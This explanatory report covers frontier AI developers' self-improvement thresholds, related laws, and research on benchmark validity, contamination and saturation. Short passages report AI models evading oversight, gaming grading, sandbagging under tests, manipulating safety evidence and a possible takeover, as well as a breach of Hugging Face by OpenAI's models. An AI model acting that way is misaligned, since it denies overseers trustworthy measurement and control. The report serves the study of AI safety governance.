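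| OpenAI, "Critical" level, April 2025 | It has a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1, April 2026 | A model "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at comparable cost | Apply strong security or justify something weaker, and review a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

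A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have lower thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model helps researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past, though the company doesn't quantify "substantially".

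Anthropic's doubling means making two years of progress in one, which is a bigger gain than it may sound. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to reach that speed, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

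OpenAI's standard is much higher. It gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time, so a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that needed 10 weeks would be moving twice as fast, which could meet Anthropic's definition if automation was a plausible cause, but would still be far from OpenAI's four weeks. OpenAI promises the most drastic action, but at a later threshold than Anthropic, which commits itself to less. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards before release or risky internal use, but not before further development.

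### What changed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI set its current thresholds in April 2025, when it stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and gave AI self-improvement its own category. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Constantin.

Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions that September to focus on the most severe threats, but in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for less severe harms. One of these levels concerns a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

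Anthropic changed its policy the most. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Earlier versions also committed it to pause if it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

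Anthropic has since revised the wording of the AI research threshold twice. In April 2026, it made clear that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. In that case, progress would be far faster than without AI, but not accelerating. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

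### Vague, self-imposed and easy to change

Critics think thresholds like these are too vague to bind anyone. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside experts couldn't tell whether the company had crossed its own Critical threshold for hacking. One thought that crossing it might require a more serious kind of software flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the breach didn't count, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works".

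The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises the same problem about the "superhuman research-scientist". AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and OpenAI gives no criterion for when this adds up to a superhuman scientist. OpenAI also doesn't define the safeguards that would let it resume development after a halt. That may be the more serious gap, because OpenAI could stop, write a standard that its existing safeguards already meet, and carry on.

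A numerical threshold reduces disagreement but doesn't end it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. Zinner reported that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards no. Cotra (2026) read METR's wider findings from October and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Arguing over whether 1.97 is close enough to 2 is still a much smaller disagreement than arguing over whether AGI has arrived.

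Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to survive and replicate without human help. A year later the company decided that this level didn't justify them. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. A precise threshold could do more harm than a vague one if it is set at the wrong level. But vague thresholds leave more to the company's own judgement, and in February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out the AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

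A company that judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to sell the model. The forum post on OpenAI's red line points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities, but none tested it for self-improvement. The post mainly recommends that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

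Anthropic has let outsiders review its risk assessments, and they have publicly disagreed with it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. METR had much more access in the autumn, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Trusting METR is an improvement on trusting Anthropic, but readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

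The most damaging complaint is that companies can change the rules when following them becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause before it ever had to act on it. It argues that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors are containing the risk and it hasn't yet done the same. Google DeepMind similarly counts a release as less risky if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards.

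This reasoning may be correct for each company and still be bad for everyone, since every careless competitor gives the others a reason to relax. That is a good reason to make the rules compulsory rather than to drop thresholds, which a regulator would also need.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have made some of this compulsory. GovAI notes that all three laws build on the companies' voluntary frameworks.

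The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk, leave a safety margin and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

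California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Companies that develop such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

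California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the law's revenue test exempts a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers from publishing a framework, even though sales figures are least informative about risk in that case.

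None of these laws sets the level of hacking or biological capability at which a developer must act. Companies still choose that level, and they can keep their legal commitments separate from their broader ones. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI (2026) put the relevant parts of its approach into its governance framework and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. A court therefore may not be able to enforce a commitment made in the broader policy.

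Both companies have asked for further steps. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

No duty in these laws depends on whether a model is AGI. The EU's term "general-purpose AI" sounds similar, but it covers models that have been on sale for years. Anthropic's policy doesn't use the term AGI. Both of OpenAI's frameworks use it to state the company's mission, but not to define a threshold, and Google DeepMind doesn't use it to define any of its levels. Huang could therefore support all of these rules and still call AGI milestones senseless. The disagreement is over what should replace the milestones. A developer that tracked only useful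 work, profitable tokens and computing power would have no particular reason to find out whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

### Does a general milestone still matter?

Some safety researchers think a list of specific thresholds isn't enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans for what it calls Exceptional AGI, a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper treats such a system as plausible by 2030 and describes what developers would need to do to prevent misuse and keep it under human control. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers readers to this paper for lists of possible safeguards. So Google DeepMind uses the concept of AGI to decide what to prepare for and specific abilities to decide when to act.

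Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A takeover would probably require planning, deception, hacking and other abilities at once, so a model might stay below every separate threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine.

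Deception is another problem, because a model that detects a safety test and hides its capabilities could undermine all the thresholds at once. The frameworks partly cover this risk. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under test, and Anthropic warns that highly capable systems might manipulate evidence about their own safety.

The AI research threshold already works somewhat like a general milestone. Anthropic measures it by progress in "aggregate capabilities", and a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" throughout the policy, including in the promises about competitors. OpenAI has gone further by proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were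 adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a very general measure, but it gives little indication of which danger has increased, and the proposal doesn't specify the first limit.

Lead time is another reason to plan for general progress. Filters and security can take months, but nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way of controlling systems more capable than people. Suppose it takes three years, the period in Christiano's warning. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in three years, a roughly thousandfold increase. For an ability that becomes dangerous at 100 hours, the warning threshold would have to be about six minutes. Hardly anyone would halt a project because a model could do six minutes of work.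 Research that takes that long therefore has to start from a forecast of general AI progress, years before models reach any specific threshold that would justify it.

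## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for?

Forecasts of general AI progress usually start from benchmark scores, so they can be no more reliable than the benchmarks. The question of construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, applies to ARC Prize's games, GDPval and the tests behind hacking thresholds. For example, a model might score highly on a reasoning test without reasoning.

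Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubted that any benchmark could measure general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to show everything in the world. Its rooms contain an arbitrary selection of objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argued that a dataset is also finite and comes from a particular time and place, so a top score on a test of "language understanding" can't justify a claim about language in general. They accepted that benchmarks are useful but objected to such broad claims.

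Every test is a sample, though. A driving examiner sees perhaps half an hour of driving on a few roads, and can still infer something about how the candidate drives on others. Several research groups have recently checked how much can be inferred from particular samples.

### What 445 papers reported

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked whether benchmark developers give reasons to trust their benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". That left 2,189 papers. A small OpenAI model screened out most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522. They kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

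A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims. For GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
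| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested case. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

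The 53.4% is probably too high, because a paper could count if its authors merely argued that their design captured what users want. Bean and colleagues also measured how well researchers justify their benchmarks, which is not quite the same as how good the benchmarks are, since a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed it. The coding also depended partly on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024, before ARC-AGI-3 and GDPval came out.

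For anyone comparing two models, the 16.0% is the most worrying figure. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and model A gets 80% while model B gets 76%. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\frac{0.76\times0.24}{200}}\approx 0.041$$

or about 4 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to exceed 8 points before anyone could rule out luck. Comparing the models question by question would often narrow that margin, but it requires results that developers rarely publish.

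Some threats to validity are easy to miss even with good statistics. Many benchmarks borrow questions from human exams, including mathematics competitions that students take without a calculator, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score on such questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

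### Tests with the same name

Psychologists have a standard way to check a test without knowing the right answer. Two French exams should rank a class of pupils in roughly the same order, which is called convergent validity. A French exam and a swimming test should agree less closely, which is called discriminant validity. If the French exam agrees better with the swimming test than with the other French exam, something is wrong with it.

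Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks into four groups for capabilities and seven for safety, according to what each benchmark's makers said it measured. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

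| What the benchmarks claim to measure | Do rankings within the group agree? | Do they differ from rankings on other subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reasoning, comprehension | Yes | No |
| Summarisation | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing harmful requests | Often weakly | Yes |
| Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | Yes, judging by individual answers | Yes |
| Detecting unsafe content | Often weakly | – |
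| Bias | Often weakly | No, they are closer to capability tests |
| Ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour | Less than with capability tests | No |

Over-refusal benchmarks are the clearest success. Researchers invented them because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Models that do better on refusal tests tend to do worse on over-refusal tests, so the two evidently measure different things.

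Knowledge and reasoning are much harder to tell apart. Desai and colleagues predicted individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, first giving each model one ability score for both benchmarks, then a separate score for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method rates a correct answer as more likely than a wrong one. Separate scores raised this chance by an average of only 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark.

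BBQ, a benchmark for bias, shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. One question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

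How a benchmark is scored can matter more to its ranking of models than its subject does. When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks into three scoring formats, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The biggest difference was between benchmarks that use a language model as the judge and the rest. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal gave rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of refusal tests with an AI judge. So if GDPval, which relies on judges' preferences, disagrees with an academic quiz that has an answer key, the difference in scoring could be a reason as well as the difference in subject.

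Weak agreement among the safety tests doesn't prove that they are bad. Bias against women in hiring and racial slurs in casual conversation could be separate problems that are both called bias. Each test might then be valid, and the mistake would be to report one of them as "the" bias score. The study covers only tasks with a single exchange, so it can't show whether benchmarks in which an agent works for hours are valid.

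### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling that material.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, in August 2024, and companies began routinely quoting scores on it at model launches. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", and in February 2026 the company recommended that people stop using it.

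OpenAI also audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. These tasks made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might have scored only about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody could tell from the 80.9% how good the model really was.

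Those percentages measure the size of the marking problem, not how many points models gained from leaked answers. A separate study by Zhu, whose work on economic benchmarks comes up below, gives a rough idea of what contamination can do across many tests. He built an index of AI prices that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. The flagged benchmarks may also have differed from the others in other ways, but contamination seems to be a bigger problem for estimating how fast AI improves than for choosing between models.

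### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a score even if no test questions have leaked, by training a model on similar tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) measured how much differences in such training affect comparisons between models.

They first tested 61 openly available models on 24 benchmarks without any extra training. Then they gave every model the same extra training on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it on that benchmark again. This meant training 1,464 versions of the models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

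Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking models. It is 1 if they put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 before the extra training and 0.76 after. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs of models before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, but their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

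There is good evidence that the extra training did not create this agreement artificially. For models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, Zhang and colleagues could largely predict the rankings after the extra training from how well each model had predicted ordinary text before it. Much of the original disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from differences in how much the models had practised for each one.

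The models were small by 2026 standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mainly multiple-choice. Outsiders generally can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way. The result shows how badly practice can distort rankings, but it can't be used to correct Astra's scores.

Some companies have gone further than practising for benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that Yann LeCun, after leaving Meta, admitted that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also describe how OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The two organisations kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

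Branford and Kraft treat both cases as warnings that powerful companies will use benchmarks for their own ends. The Llama case supports this well because a senior insider admitted it. The FrontierMath case shows a conflict of interest and poor disclosure, but not that OpenAI trained on the problems. Outside testers should therefore disclose who pays them.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Even an honest, well-designed benchmark can become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

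Their index compares the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best model's, $s_5$, with the margin of error on that gap:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

If the gap is tiny compared with the margin of error, *S* is close to 1, and the benchmark no longer separates the leaders. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when *S* is 0.7 or higher.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the margin of error. They used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to stop a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions from dominating. Suppose the best model gets 92% on a benchmark of 900 questions and the fifth-best gets 88%. Under their method, the benchmark is treated as having 30 questions, so its index is about 0.77 and it counts as highly saturated. With all 900 questions, the index is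 about 0.0003, which indicates almost no saturation.

The study's own checks show the same sensitivity. Using the full number of questions left the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore good evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that almost half are saturated.

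Age seems to matter, though less than one might expect. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller margin of error.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way. Benchmarks written by experts appeared to last longer. The study gives ARC-AGI as an example, but the first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated.

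A benchmark can be saturated and still valid. If a test really measures whether a model can add two numbers, and every model scores 100%, it's reasonable to conclude that they can all add. But without evidence that a test is valid, people can't tell whether the models have mastered the ability or only the test. Nearly half of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues included no such evidence.

### One general factor

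If knowledge tests and reasoning tests rank models in the same order, the models may differ mainly in one respect. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests.

In the simplest version, a model's score on benchmark *j*, measured relative to the average model, is

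$$z_j=\lambda_j g+\varepsilon_j$$

where *g* is the model's position on the general factor, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly it depends on *g*, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything specific to that benchmark. If a coding test has a loading of 0.9 and a science test has one of 0.8, the correlation between them should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, even though they have no questions in common.

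A general factor is a pattern in scores, and finding one doesn't show what causes it. In a primary school, vocabulary would correlate strongly with foot size, because older children know more words and have bigger feet. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more computing power, more data and better training methods all at once, so their scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if the benchmarks measure separate abilities.

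The general factor might also reflect practice, if some developers train harder for every test. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes this less likely. Before the extra training, the strongest dimension accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. Once every model had the same practice, it accounted for 86%, and for 93% among models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Unequal practice had been hiding the general dimension rather than producing it. In both cases, the dimension correlated well with the computing power that developers had used to train the models.

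This partly answers Raji and colleagues. A finite benchmark can't contain everything, but if scores on most tests move together, a limited set of questions can reveal a lot about how a model would do on other questions. But all of these tests are finite benchmarks too, so the pattern may not hold for abilities that none of them covers.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to treating such a pattern as a real quantity called intelligence. They would measure generality directly, by a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks and by how predictably it succeeds on easier tasks and fails on harder ones. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. But people may vote for the more pleasant answer rather than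 the more accurate one, so the mismatch doesn't show which measure is at fault. Measuring generality this way also requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count, so it has the same problem as the museum.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something else?

People who want to replace general tests with tests of paid work usually assume that the two measure different things. Zhu checked this using data on twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times.

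Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (a set of tasks on a computer's command line), and two tests of agents' tool use, one of them in banking. The other eight covered areas such as graduate-level science, physics research, long documents and following instructions. Every pair of the twelve correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses before looking at the scores, with a numerical test for each.

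| Hypothesis | What would support it | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | It has more than 50% of the shared variation | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it, and for more than of any other factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| 2b. Adjusting for date makes it much weaker | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
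| 3. Economic benchmarks have a factor of their own | A statistical rule finds one after the adjustment for date | The rule finds only one factor in total | No |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four benchmarks show it | Yes overall, and on three of the four | Yes, with some methods |

The 74.5% comes from an analysis with three factors, whose squared loadings add up to 7.79 for the first factor, 2.34 for the second and 0.32 for the third. The first factor's share is therefore 7.79 out of 10.45. This is a share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, not of all the differences between models.

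The link with release date makes a leaderboard largely a list of models by age. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. He had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, so he reported the 14.9-point fall as a failure. But the margin of error ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33, so we can conclude little from the near miss. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points. The general factor remained in both cases, so it doesn't only reflect newer models being better at everything.

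Zhu decided how many factors to keep by comparing the data with random numbers. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its limit of 1.57. By this rule, the twelve benchmarks have one factor, and the economic ones do not form a separate factor.

When he extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But so did a second, harder version of Terminal-Bench, which he had classed as scientific coding, and a knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers. Both loaded on this factor more heavily than the two tool-use tests did, so "economic value" doesn't seem to be the right name for it.

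Zhu tested the fourth hypothesis by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 80.8%. In units where the typical spread between models is 1, the usual error fell by about 9%, from 0.474 to 0.433.

The economic benchmarks don't form a group of their own, but a single index omits information that helps to predict them. These results are compatible, because a pattern can be too faint to stand out from random noise as a separate factor in a fairly small sample and still improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the information missing from the single index isn't specific to paid work.

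The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with the two linear methods Zhu tried, which made the best predictions, but reversed with two methods based on decision trees. Only 96 of the 421 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and he tested all four hypotheses on those 96. When he hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so he didn't test whether academic benchmarks alone could predict economic ones. The data come from one day on one leaderboard, which did not include ARC-AGI-3.

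Within those limits, the study suggests that economic benchmarks don't radically change how models rank. A company that picked a model by its average score on mostly academic tests would usually have picked one that also did well on GDPval. Huang and Nadella may be right that useful work matters more than AGI, but scores on general tests have been related to performance on professional tasks, at least as economic benchmarks represent them.

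This doesn't show that economic benchmarks are redundant, because Zhu's method puts every benchmark on the same scale and only compares models with one another. If every model's work on GDPval became half as good, the correlations could stay the same, but the drop would matter to an employer. The better argument for economic benchmarks is that they can show a buyer whether a model's work is good enough to use, not that they detect a separate economic ability.

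### Rankings that survive and scores that don't

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, co-authored the study on equal practice. He thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

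ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, guided nearly a decade of real progress in computer vision. That progress was surprising because, according to statistical theory, researchers should keep test questions secret and use them sparingly. AI researchers instead put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years, which should have produced models that were good only at the test.

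Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, while absolute scores don't. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other sets of images. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy did not carry over, and Hardt notes that it often doesn't even between similar datasets.

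If he is right, benchmarks are much better suited to ranking models than to uses that depend on the absolute score. A buyer choosing between two models needs only the ranking. Someone who announces AGI because a model has passed 95%, or who sets a capability threshold at 50% on a hacking test, relies on the absolute score. A safety team can still use such a test as a warning, but it would need separate evidence of what a model that scores 50% can do to a real computer system.

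Language models have also made rankings less dependable. On the 24 benchmarks that Hardt and his colleagues studied, the order of models often changed from one benchmark to the next. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice, which made the rankings more consistent. Changing the harness can also reverse the order, as the two leading models' results on ARC-AGI-3 show, so it helps to report results in a common harness.

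Averaging over many benchmarks creates a problem that Hardt compares to the design of voting systems. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on two of them and finishes just behind it on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A's average place drops to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model's scores have changed.

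| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Weak model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Weak model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but someone must then decide how many points on one test equal a point on another. Hardt says there is no perfect solution, and that the more varied the benchmarks are, the more sensitive the overall ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for tests of AGI, which have to be varied to be convincing. It is another reason to publish a whole profile of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

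Publishing more detail would make other faults easier to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and testers should release each model's answer to each question, not just its total score. The paper describes a collection of more than 10.7 million such answers from 444 models. Outsiders could use such data to spot questions that good models fail more often than bad ones, which may mean that the answer key is wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults of this kind, but only 18 months after the benchmark's release. Published questions can leak into training data, but a tester with secret questions, such as the ARC Prize Foundation, could still publish which ones each model got right without revealing the questions.

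Hardt considers the last problem existential. As models overtake the people who mark their work, researchers are running out of ways to test them, and a natural response is to let one model judge another. AI judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some human verdicts, but Hardt says that when the judge is no better than the models it is judging, even the best method helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. With such a judge, OpenAI's original GDPval study would still have needed at least 990 expert comparisons for each model, instead of 1,980.

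## Do benchmark scores predict useful work and economic growth?

Two benchmarks can rank models the same way without predicting whether staff will get more done with a better model or whether the economy will grow faster. Whether they predict these outcomes is a question of predictive validity. The evidence is strongest for single tasks, because researchers can run experiments on them. It is weaker for firms and weakest for whole economies.

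### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025 the best models could fix about half of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models of that period helped experienced programmers with their own work. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. Tasks took about two hours, and when developers could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

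The effect of AI is

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1$$

and it came out at +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand, they needed 119 minutes and thought they had needed 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

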